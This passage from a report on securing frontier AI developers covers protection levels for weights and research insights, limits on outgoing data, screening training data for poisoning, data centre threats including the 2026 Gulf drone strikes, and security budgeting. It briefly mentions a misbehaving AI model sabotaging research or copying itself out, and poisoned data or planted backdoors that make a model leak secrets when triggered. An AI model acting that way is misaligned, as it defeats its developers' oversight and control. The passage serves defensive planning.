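- Suppliers undergo continuous assessment, and buyers inspect and test critical parts for tampering before use.

This design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the task force had in mind. A company could not use the isolated network to sell access to the model over the internet. The task force acknowledges that the limit on outgoing data could also prevent companies from training one model across several distant sites, and it is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help. These are large uncertainties for a standard that companies are supposed to start building towards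 now, but a company that waited for answers would probably miss the 2028 or 2029 target.

The draft covers more assets than RAND's 2024 study. Besides weights, it covers research and software that could help a rival build similar models, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. Its goals are to preserve their integrity and availability as well as their secrecy. It also treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems, but leaves specific defences against this to a later version.

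### Separate levels for research knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to algorithmic insights. They found 44 attack routes in the same nine categories, 38 of which came from the study of weights. The six new ones included surveillance of offices, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing secrets out of employees in conversation. Several routes, such as exploiting exposed passwords and former employees, were feasible even for amateurs, mostly because they rely on a company's mistakes rather than an attacker's skill.

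The study sets five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Each level starts from the matching protection for weights and adds measures to protect knowledge held by people.

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, software that detects intruders |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers |
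| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code words and access lists, no personal devices or removable drives, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | No one works in two top compartments, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. Suppose the invented company has 12 sensitive insights and 60 researchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking whatever they know. If everyone knows everything, each insight has a 5.8% chance of leaking in a year. If the company creates four compartments, each with three insights and 15 researchers, the chance for each insight falls to 1.5%. The chance of some leak is still 5.8%, because any of the 60 researchers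 could leak, but each could reveal only three insights instead of 12.

Compartments also stop honest researchers from combining ideas. A specialist in training methods may never hear about a discovery in data cleaning that would have solved her problem. AI assistants can also undermine compartments, since a coding tool that can read the company's whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another.

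The experts agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 and on the danger from insiders and spies, but disagreed about some physical measures. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. The 20 participants were mainly security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research, so the study is more reliable on what the measures would prevent than on how much they would slow research.

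A company can reasonably choose different levels of protection for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects weights to level 4 and insights to level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Another reason is that strong protection for insights restricts how every researcher talks, travels and works, whereas a company can protect weights largely by restricting machines and a fairly small number of accounts. An insight may also become obsolete before the company finishes building a facility to protect it.

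The company in that example should be clear that it has accepted a risk that a determined insider or a foreign intelligence service could probably take its methods, since ISL2 is meant to stop opportunists. The opposite choice, protecting insights strongly and weights weakly, makes little sense because a thief can learn some of the methods from the weights.

### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

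The limit on outgoing data shows why one control can suit weights and fail for insights. The time needed to send a file is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

| What the thief sends | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| A compressed version, 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A written description of an insight, 10 kilobytes | 0.0008 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

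If the company limits outbound data to 1 megabit per second, a thief needs about six months to remove the full weights, and the company has that long to notice. But the thief could send out a description of a valuable insight in less than a tenth of a second. A limit low enough to prevent that would also block ordinary email, and the thief could still remember the idea and walk out.

Even for weights, the company should base its calculations on the smallest version worth stealing. For the theft of the 500-gigabyte compressed version to take a full year, the limit has to be about 127 kilobits a second. That limit must apply to the combined outgoing traffic from every environment that holds the weights. If the invented company sets a separate limit of 1 megabit a second on each of the four environments that serve its model, a thief who controls all four can take a quarter of the compressed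 weights from each and finish in under 12 days.

Hardware should enforce the limit, because an attacker who takes over a server can change its software settings. Thiergart and colleagues treat the hardware limit as a last defence that works even if nobody detects the theft. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, which is one reason to have guards and searches.

Experts consulted for RAND's 2024 study argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends partly on how many people use the model. If a word fragment takes up about 4 bytes and each user receives 50 fragments a second, 1 megabit a second is enough for 625 simultaneous users, which might be plenty for a research department. A public service with 100,000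 simultaneous users would need 160 megabits a second, and at that speed someone could copy out the full weights in 28 hours.

The thief could not use all of that capacity without cutting off customers, which someone would notice. If he could use only 1% of it unnoticed, the theft would take 116 days. So a limit can still help protect a public service, provided the company also checks that the outgoing data consists of real answers. The SL5 draft suggests ways to reduce legitimate traffic, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending summaries instead of full results. The method depends on the weights being much larger than the data that has to leave, so it gives little protection to a small model with many users.

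### Protecting training data against alteration

Alteration is often a greater danger to data than theft, since every model trained on an altered dataset may inherit the fault. A limit on outgoing data does not prevent poisoning, because the attacker is trying to get data in. RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, not poisoning, so a developer that meets SL3 for its weights may not meet it for its data.

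Poisoning can also be a step towards theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker might plant data that makes a finished model reveal secret techniques when given a particular prompt.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would require all outside data to enter a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems, where software screens it for poisoning and other attacks. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The rule applies to text, images, sound, video and code, with stricter screening for data that could do more harm, such as training data. The task force admits that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

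Screening the data is difficult partly because there is so much of it. Suppose the invented company collects 10 terabytes of text in documents of 10 kilobytes each, which makes a billion documents. If its screening software wrongly flags one in every thousand, people have to review a million harmless documents. At a minute each, this would take more than eight people working full time for a year. If an attacker has planted 1,000 poisoned documents and the software catches 99% of them, ten still get through. Whether ten could do any damage depends on the attack.

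Since screening is unreliable, the company should combine it with controls that do not depend on recognising bad data. It can record the hash of every dataset it accepts, require two people to approve any later change, and keep an original copy that the training staff cannot edit. These controls do not protect against poisoning that happened before the company collected the data, so it still needs the source records that the UK code calls for.

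Data that was never public, such as customer records and human ratings, also needs a secrecy target, perhaps as high as the target for a valuable insight.

### Targets for the invented company

The company can now write a target for each asset before anyone looks for flaws.

| Asset | Loss to prevent | Attacker to withstand | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Theft | OC4 | SL4, with SL3 as the first stage |
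| Three most transferable insights | Theft | OC3, including insiders | ISL3 |
| Other sensitive insights | Theft | OC2 | ISL2 |
| Training data | Unnoticed alteration | OC3 | Staging, screening, hashes and two-person approval |

The weights have the highest target because the company could never recover them once stolen, and a state could steal them for a small fraction of what they cost to produce. SL5 would be the right target if the company expected the model to automate most AI research, since a powerful state might then make stealing it a top priority. The last row describes measures instead of a level because nobody has published a comparable scale for training data.

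Each target should specify the kind of loss to prevent, such as theft or tampering, as well as the attacker. A target such as "Protect the training data to level 3" could lead a team to encrypt the data while leaving dozens of people able to change it. The company should revisit its targets when a model's abilities change, when it publishes a model, or when it learns of a new kind of attacker. A long list of flaws may be a reason to delay a launch, but it is not a good reason to lower a target.

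### What a company's pledge is worth

Some AI companies have published voluntary policies that tie a model's safety measures, including security, to what the model can do and how dangerous it could be. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet contain concrete security plans. RAND meant its five security levels to help fill that gap.

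Two companies can both promise to protect their models against criminal groups but mean different things. One might include its own employees among the possible thieves, as RAND does in OC3, while the other does not. The second promise is much easier to keep. A company could therefore weaken its policy without renaming the security level, either by removing insiders from its definition or by raising the ability a model must show before the stronger level applies.

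If a company tests a model's abilities only after training, the weights may have spent months under weaker protection. A pledge is more useful if it requires the higher level of protection as soon as the company expects a model to cross the threshold. It also matters who decides, and even under the SL5 draft, each company designates the models that need SL5.

The task force thanks security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former one from Google DeepMind, among others, for contributing to the draft. It says that contributing does not mean they endorse all of it. Helping to write a standard also does not commit a company to meeting it.

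The most serious objection to all these levels is that outsiders usually have to trust a company's claim to have reached one. RAND did not design its 2024 benchmarks for checking compliance, and it called judging whether a real system meets them difficult and even controversial. The newer documents may make this easier, because an auditor can check 262 specific controls more readily than a general claim to withstand criminals. But a company could have every control on the list and still be easy to steal from if the controls work badly or the list omits something.

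Testing gives more direct evidence, but it also has limits. Suppose 20 independent test attacks on the invented company all fail. The chance of success could still be as high as 14% per attack, because at that rate all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to attackers like the testers. Reproducing 20 full OC4 operations would cost the company up to $200 million, and no private tester could legally do everything that an intelligence service does. It is therefore much easier to show through testing that a company has not reached SL4 than to show that it has.

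The nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards rather than relying on pledges alone, and RAND has studied how they do it to find lessons for AI developers and the US government. Until AI has similar enforcement, a company can make its security claim easier to believe by publishing which attackers, assets and sites the claim covers, and by letting an independent assessor report on the gaps. Some details would have to stay secret, since a precise list of weaknesses would help a thief.

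## Protecting training compute and data centres

The invented company has set security targets for its weights, insights and training data, but not for its training cluster, which ranked fourth among its critical assets. RAND's security levels describe how hard an asset should be to steal, so they don't provide a target for a data centre, which can't be copied. An attacker can instead shut the machines down, corrupt their calculations, run other work on them, or use them to reach the weights in their memory.

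The company can express most of its protection target for compute as a maximum number of days of lost training. Under the board's $500 million limit on losses, no single event may stop training for more than 83 days. The same limit applies to training that goes wrong unnoticed, since a spoiled day costs at least as much as an idle one. Machines that load the weights must also meet SL4, the target for the weights.

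Hijacking costs less but is easier to miss. Someone who secretly used 1% of the accelerators would take $60,000 of computing a day, or about $22 million a year, and the 1,000 missing accelerators might pass for ordinary breakdowns. The company could catch this by comparing the job scheduler's records with each accelerator's power use, as long as different people control the two sets of records.

### The parts of a cluster

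A part's importance depends largely on how long the company would wait for another one. The wait times below are the invented company's first guesses, not industry figures, and it should replace them with delivery dates that its suppliers will put in writing.

| Part | What an attacker could do | Assumed time to replace or restore |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Destroy them or make them give wrong results | Hours from spares, months for thousands |
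| Network between the chips | Stop every job that uses it | Weeks |
| Cooling | Force the chips to shut down | Weeks to months |
| Transformers and power connections | Cut off the electricity | Six months or more |
| Firmware | Keep control of a machine after engineers wipe it | Days, or months if the boards need replacing |
| Job scheduler | Stop jobs or start new ones | Hours to days |
| Administrator accounts | Change settings on any of the systems above | Hours, plus the time to find what changed |
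| Building | Burn, flood or bomb it | A year or more |
| Staff | Bribe, threaten or recruit them | Months to hire and train others |

Firmware is the software built into a piece of hardware, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ranks firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. It gives particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board that lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely. An intruder who controls it can change how the server starts up and stay in control after engineers reinstall the operating system or replace the disks. Engineers therefore need a way to check firmware against a trusted original before they return a machine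 to work.

### Failures that stop a run and failures that spoil it

Large clusters often break down even when nobody attacks them. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one broken machine can halt a training run that has lasted weeks. Checkpoints limit how much work is lost. If the invented company saves one every two hours, a failure wastes an hour's work on average, which costs $250,000. If failures came every hour, the run would seldom reach its next checkpoint, so the company would have to save more often or use software that works around broken machines.

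Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without reporting an error, is worse because the run continues. Many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and the errors can affect a whole model because the chips repeatedly combine their results. Attackers can cause similar faults. Researchers have shown that a program can disturb an accelerator's memory enough to make a model much less accurate. Thiergart warned in her 2025 talk that covert sabotage might have only a gradual effect at first but still set a developer back substantially.

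If the invented company discovers a fault that began 30 days ago, it has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat $180 million of training. Its latest ten checkpoints would cover only 20 hours, so it should also keep at least one checkpoint from each week until the run is over and the model has passed its tests.

Regular testing shortens the time a bad chip can go unnoticed. If the company takes 1% of its accelerators out of service each day for testing, it loses $60,000 of computing a day and needs 100 days to test them all, which is longer than its 83-day limit. Testing 5% a day costs $300,000 a day and covers them all in 20 days. Testing chips would not catch a saboteur who changes the training code, so the company also needs a second person to approve code changes and should occasionally repeat calculations on separate machines.

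Checkpoints, spare machines and a second site each protect against different events:

| Event | Checkpoints on site | Spare machines on site | Second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server breaks | Save most of the work | Let the run restart quickly | Adds little |
| A chip gives wrong results | Help if they predate the fault | Replace the chip once someone finds it | May hold copies of the same bad checkpoints |
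| An intruder takes over an administrator's account | The intruder may delete them | The intruder may control them too | Helps if it has separate administrators |
| Fire destroys the building | Burn with it | Burn with it | Saves the model, and can continue training if it has enough chips |

A training run that needs two sites will stop if either fails, so splitting a run between sites does not always provide the fault tolerance that Guo and Tomlinson list among its benefits. They also warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic between sites.

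Backing up to a second site over the network conflicts with the limit on outgoing data that protects the weights, since a full checkpoint would take about six months to send at 1 megabit a second. Staff could instead carry checkpoints there on encrypted drives. With weekly deliveries, if the main site were destroyed, the company would lose the cluster and up to a week of training ($42 million). The copies at the second site would need the same protection as those at the first.

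### Dividing duties with a cloud provider

Many developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the people who guard the building and repair the machines work for someone else. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem in which customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the data centre's operator has to protect itself from malicious code that customers might run. Sharing hardware makes this harder, because if an operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left there.

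The contract has to give each duty to somebody. A reasonable division would be:

| | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Runs and guards them, and commits to repair times | Compares those times with the longest outage it can tolerate |
| Chips and firmware | Installs, updates and replaces them | Checks what a machine is running before loading weights |
| Accounts | Limits and records its own staff's access | Does the same for its own staff |
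| Weights and checkpoints | Destroys failed disks on site | Encrypts the files, holds the keys and keeps copies elsewhere |
| Incidents | Reports them within an agreed number of hours | Decides whether to stop the run |

Repair times deserve particular attention because a provider may promise only to refund the rent, which would not make up for the six months the developer lost.

The developer also needs a way to check the provider's work. With confidential computing, a processor handles data inside a protected area that the provider's administrators cannot read, and the machine can produce signed evidence of the software it is running. Anthropic has described a version of this for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The technique protects secrecy but does not keep machines running during a power cut. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*,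 Aarne suggests combining such evidence with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outsiders can check the building as well as the machines.

A general security certificate is weaker evidence that a training site is secure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that sites used to train the most advanced models are a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value that determined states and skilled insiders will target them. A developer should therefore ask which attackers the certificate's assessors considered.

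### The 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that the strikes started fires and forced the authorities to cut the power, and that the water used to put out the fires did further damage. It also reports that banking apps and corporate services in the region went down.

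Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centres designed to fail independently. The first strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Christian (2026) concludes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Separate zones protect well against a local fire or a broken transformer, but an enemy can deliberately hit more than one zone.

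At the end of April, Amazon expected restoration in the UAE to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon gave no date for restoring service in either country and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

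The attacks show that a well-funded operator can need more than half a year to repair a damaged site, and that a backup in the same region may not survive. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities, so the attacks do not show what would happen to a large training run. The Journal notes that AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier targets.

Operators have responded mainly by moving data and reconsidering where to build:

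- Amazon told customers to move to other regions, and the UAE let some organisations send data abroad despite its usual restrictions.
- Oracle has become reluctant to say where all its Gulf sites are. One of its executives told The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that customers now also ask about moving a national cloud service to another country in an emergency.
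- The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus over several places, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Its officials have also raised the idea of underground sites and nearby drone defences.

The plans for the UAE are still only proposals. Secrecy will do less to protect a site that uses as much electricity as a small city. Insurance has become much more expensive, but EnterpriseAM found in late October that construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf.

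### Power, water and suppliers

An attacker can also stop a data centre by disrupting the services it depends on. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard forced a water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, into manual operation. Neither group was attacking a data centre, but many large data centres depend on small utilities with few computer specialists.

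According to the project's figures, a medium-sized data centre uses about 300,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, so it could store three days' supply in one large tank. The largest sites use up to 5 million gallons a day, and three days' supply would fill more than 20 Olympic swimming pools. Their operators would probably do better to arrange a second water source or use a cooling system that needs less water.

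The project also warns that attackers could harm the power grid through a data centre by suddenly raising or lowering its power demand by more than 100 megawatts. If each of the invented company's accelerators draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the whole cluster uses 140 megawatts. An attacker who controlled the job scheduler could stop and start every job at once. The company should therefore limit sudden changes in load with equipment that the scheduler cannot override.

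Cooling controllers, fire suppression controls and power distribution units come from a small number of vendors, whose own suppliers are often hard to trace. A spare from the same vendor protects against a breakdown, but may have the same flaw or backdoor as the original. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US research institute IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map these supply chains.

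Some of the American Security Project's details need correcting. It says that Iran struck three Amazon sites, but Amazon reported two direct hits and a third site, in Bahrain, damaged by a drone strike nearby. The difference matters for building design because a near miss was enough to cause damage. In a passage about US sites, the project also says that 79% of data centre markets are exposed to acute climate risk, but the headline of the press release it cites refers to 79% of global capacity.

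### What an outage costs

At $6 million a day, a software fault that stopped the invented company's cluster for three days would waste $18 million. If an attacker destroyed the site's only main transformer and a new one took six months to arrive, the company would pay for 182 idle days:

182 × $6 million = $1.092 billion

That is about 60 times the cost of the three-day stoppage and more than twice what the board will tolerate. The six months is an assumption, but Amazon's experience in the Gulf suggests it is not extreme.

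The true cost could be much higher, because the calculation covers only the rent on idle machines. It omits repairs, staff wages, lost sales and the advantage rivals would gain while the next model was late. The Journal puts the cost of AI data centres at at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including servers, so replacing a destroyed 140-megawatt site would cost about $7 billion. The developer or its provider would have to pay, depending on who owned the site and what the insurance covered.

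The cost could also be lower. The developer may not have to pay rent during a power outage, as when Amazon suspended billing for its customers in the UAE. It might also rent machines elsewhere, but the American Security Project finds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so 100,000 accelerators would be hard to get at short notice.

The site's layout also affects how much the company could lose. If five transformers each supplied a fifth of the cluster, losing one for six months would idle $218 million of capacity, which is within the board's limit. The company can work this out without knowing of any flaws in its defences. The benefit depends on the training software being able to run on 80% of the machines, and on the transformers standing far enough apart that one fire or drone would not destroy them all.

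A complete duplicate cluster would give better protection but would cost another $2.2 billion a year, twice the cost of the outage it is meant to prevent. It would make sense only if the company used it for work that could be interrupted, such as less urgent research. A spare transformer would probably cost far less, but it takes a long time to arrive, so the company has to order it well before anything goes wrong.

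### RAND's design for secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility built to protect a trained model at SL5, the highest security level. In 2024, RAND had judged that level out of reach. The study argues that operators could build these centres today with proven technologies, largely by giving up features that other data centres have.

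The design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions, so that an intruder who enters one does not automatically reach the rest. Data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, control the links. Engineers formally verify the rules for passing data between partitions, which means they prove mathematically that the rules meet their specification.

None of these elements gives complete protection. A model's answers need a path out, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Diodes make that path easier to control because an attacker cannot also use it to send commands in. A formal proof covers only what the specification includes, so if the engineers did not consider that a machine's power use might reveal secrets, their proof would not rule out that leak.

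RAND accepts that the centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects rather than general use. Comer and Young (2026) make similar choices in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of threats, wrote down each step the data centre had to perform, and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting service may be slow or intermittent, runs on purpose-built systems and needs very few people on site. It could work for an analyst who can wait for an answer, but not for a company with millions of chatbot customers.

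RAND's claim that the technologies are proven applies to the data centre's individual components. The study recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the evidence that the whole centre would withstand an attack by a state is still theoretical.

### How much of the design suits training

Training is harder to protect in this way, partly because it uses many more machines. The invented company could hold one copy of its model on 11 accelerators, but its training cluster has 100,000, all exchanging data at high speed. Verified gates between individual chips would slow the work far too much, so the company would have to put the whole cluster inside one boundary and trust everything in it. Researchers also revise their training code often, which conflicts with keeping the software fixed.

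Frequent breakdowns make it harder to keep people out of the data centre, but the company could partly solve this by installing spare machines. If 20 accelerators failed each day, 2,000 would be out of use after a 100-day run, or 2% of the cluster. Installing that many extra at the start would cost $120,000 a day, or $12 million for the run. Repair staff would then need to enter much less often, though they would still have to deal with failures in the network, power and cooling.

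One-way links suit training fairly well because the cluster needs a large flow of data in but, until the run ends, has to send out little except progress reports, which could leave through a slow diode. When the run ends, staff could carry the finished weights out on an encrypted drive. The company could use this setup for its final, longest run, with code it has already tested and frozen, and keep experiments on a more ordinary cluster. In 2025, Thiergart asked what radically simpler training software would look like. RAND's design does not address this question because it starts with an already trained model.

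## Paying for protection and deciding what comes first

The invented company has now ranked its assets and set protection targets for the most important ones, but it can't meet every target at once. To set a budget, it compares each target with the protection it already has and lists the measures that would close the gap. For each measure, it estimates the cost, the expected annual loss it would prevent, and how long it would take to complete.

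The company budgets by ranking protective measures rather than assets, so the most critical asset won't necessarily get the most money. Making one asset slightly safer may be very expensive, while a cheap change may make another much safer. The company also needs to know roughly how much to spend in total, and economists have a well-known model for that.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modeled a company deciding how much more to spend to protect a set of information. The table lists the quantities in their model, with the invented company's estimates for the theft of its unreleased weights.

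| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Loss if an attack succeeds | $5 billion |
| t | Chance that someone attacks during the year | 40% |
| v | Chance that the attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more | 10% |
| z | Extra spending on security | To be decided |
| S(z, v) | Chance that the attack succeeds after that spending | Depends on z |

Multiplying the first three gives a 4% yearly chance of losing $5 billion, or an expected loss of $200 million. This is ten times the earlier estimate for the weight store because it covers every copy of the model and includes the sales the company would lose to whoever stole it. The net benefit of spending z is

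(v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

The model assumes that each extra dollar spent on security reduces risk, but by less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes a vulnerable asset perfectly safe. Spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but doesn't affect the chance that someone attempts one. The model covers a single threat over a single period. It also assumes the company is risk-neutral, so a 4% chance of losing $5 billion is equal to a certain loss of $200 million in the company's view.

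Suppose the first $20 million would halve the chance that an attack succeeds. In one of the families of cases that Gordon and Loeb studied, the chance would then follow

S(z, v) = v ÷ (1 + z / $20 million)

and halving it again would cost another $40 million. The best amount to spend is about $43 million, which cuts the expected loss from $200 million to $63 million. If the company spent $60 million instead, the extra $17 million would prevent only another $13 million of expected loss.

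Gordon and Loeb proved that in two broad families of cases the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For the invented company the ceiling is

$200 million ÷ e ≈ $74 million

A simpler case, in which each dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same proportion k, shows where e comes from. If x is k multiplied by the expected loss, the best share of the expected loss to spend is ln(x) ÷ x. This share is small both when spending barely reduces the risk and when it is so effective that a little is enough. It peaks between these extremes, at x = e, where it equals 1/e.

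The 37% figure is a maximum, so a company that treats it as a recommended budget will usually overspend. In the example above, the best amount to spend was 22% of the expected loss, and with that formula it never exceeds 25%. The maximum applies only to spending beyond the protection a company already has.

In one of the model's two families, protecting an extremely vulnerable asset costs more than it is worth. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending makes sense only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. An AI developer might face this problem with a training trick that hundreds of people already know. It needs at least a rough estimate of vulnerability to find out, so any budget it writes before assessing vulnerabilities is provisional.

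### Exceptions to the 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb did not claim that their ceiling held in every case. Mathematicians later extended it to many other cases, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, but it fails when certain assumptions do not hold. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, some of which dropped the assumption that each dollar helps less than the last.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a counterexample that keeps all the original assumptions. He started from a case in which a fixed sum, b, buys complete security:

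S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 above it

If k is just above 2 and b is $200 million, the invented company should spend almost $100 million, or 50% of its expected loss. Willemson then showed that a small change to the curve satisfies Gordon and Loeb's rule against perfect security without changing the answer. When he dropped a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, k could approach 1 and the best spending could approach 100% of the expected loss. If k is almost 1 and complete security costs $190 million, every dollar spent removes about $1.05 of expected loss, so the company has no reason to stop before spending the full $190 million.

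Fixed costs can also raise the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company could buy security in small amounts, but acknowledged that a fixed cost raises the best share to spend by that cost divided by the expected loss. If the invented company had to spend $20 million before a measure did any good, the ceiling would rise from 37% to 47%. Many of the strongest protections work like this, because a partial version, such as a half-shielded building, keeps nobody out.

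The model also doesn't account for intelligent attackers, who can change their plans in response to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also invests rationally, and finds that the Gordon-Loeb figure is too low over broad ranges of initial vulnerability. The defender's best spending can be as high as the entire potential loss. The original model also assumes a constant threat, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes that assumption. Attacks on an AI developer might well come in clusters, for example after news spreads that it has trained an unusually capable model.

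The $74 million figure is therefore useful for checking a budget made up of many small improvements, but it is a poor reason to reject a single large project.

### Estimating the chance of a rare theft

The ceiling is only as reliable as the 4% estimate used to calculate it. Gordon and Loeb admitted there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from data on millions of drivers, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and RAND could count only one or two leaks of top models by 2024.

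Suppose ten similar companies had each operated for three years, with one known theft among them. That is one theft in 30 company-years, or about 3% per company per year. But this record is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, and it could also omit thefts that nobody noticed.

The invented company has already produced three estimates of its own:

| Basis | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss | 37% ceiling |
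|---|---|---|---|
| First guess, for the weight store alone | 2% | $100 million | $37 million |
| Current estimate | 4% | $200 million | $74 million |
| 240 accounts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 21% | $1.05 billion | $386 million |

None of these is obviously wrong. The last depends on a figure of 1 in 1,000 that the company made up to compare environments, and the other two are guesses about the whole system. A board that sees only the middle row might think it has a precise answer, so it would do better to see all three and ask which decisions change between them.

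### Losses to the company and losses to others

The calculation so far includes only the company's own losses. If a thief could use the model to attack hospitals or help build weapons, other people would suffer too. If this harm made the total loss five times larger, or $25 billion, the expected loss would rise to $1 billion a year and the ceiling on spending to about $368 million. The company has no commercial reason to spend the extra $294 million unless customers will pay for it or the law makes the company liable.

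Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report, argues that externalities can make it rational for companies to spend less on cybersecurity than would be best for society. In a proposal for a national effort on AI security, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the example of a foreign government that plants backdoors in an AI system for use in a future war. IFP points out that the backdoors would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

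Competition can discourage a developer from spending more on security. In its advice to the US government on AI policy, IFP (2025) argued that a developer that invested enough to resist China's best hackers would risk falling behind rivals that did not. An executive could therefore want better security and still decide not to pay for it alone.

These arguments explain why companies might spend too little, but not by how much. The factor of five is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for the harm a stolen model would do. The $368 million is not a sensible limit on public spending. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model because people will reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe.

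### Public money, shared facilities and mandates

A government can close some of the gap without paying the developer in cash. IFP's 2025 advice proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits for very large data centres and help with power supplies and financing. In return, the developers would have to meet security requirements. Strong security would then help a company build faster, which makes this arrangement more attractive than an unfunded duty. The government would still have to check that companies met the requirements.

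A private company cannot run spies or read secret intelligence about who is planning to attack it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends that US agencies share such warnings with AI developers and offer them security services like those the Department of Energy already provides to electricity companies. This seems the easiest kind of public help to justify, since developers could not buy it themselves.

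The case for public money is also fairly strong for testing new designs, because every developer could use the results. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino call for a small pilot of a secure facility for running models, to test its feasibility and cost. They also want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main technical body for advanced AI. IFP's national plan also begins with pilots. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, owned and run by the government in partnership with companies, at a cost of "tens of billions". That range is too wide to budget for, and a pilot would be a cheap way to narrow it.

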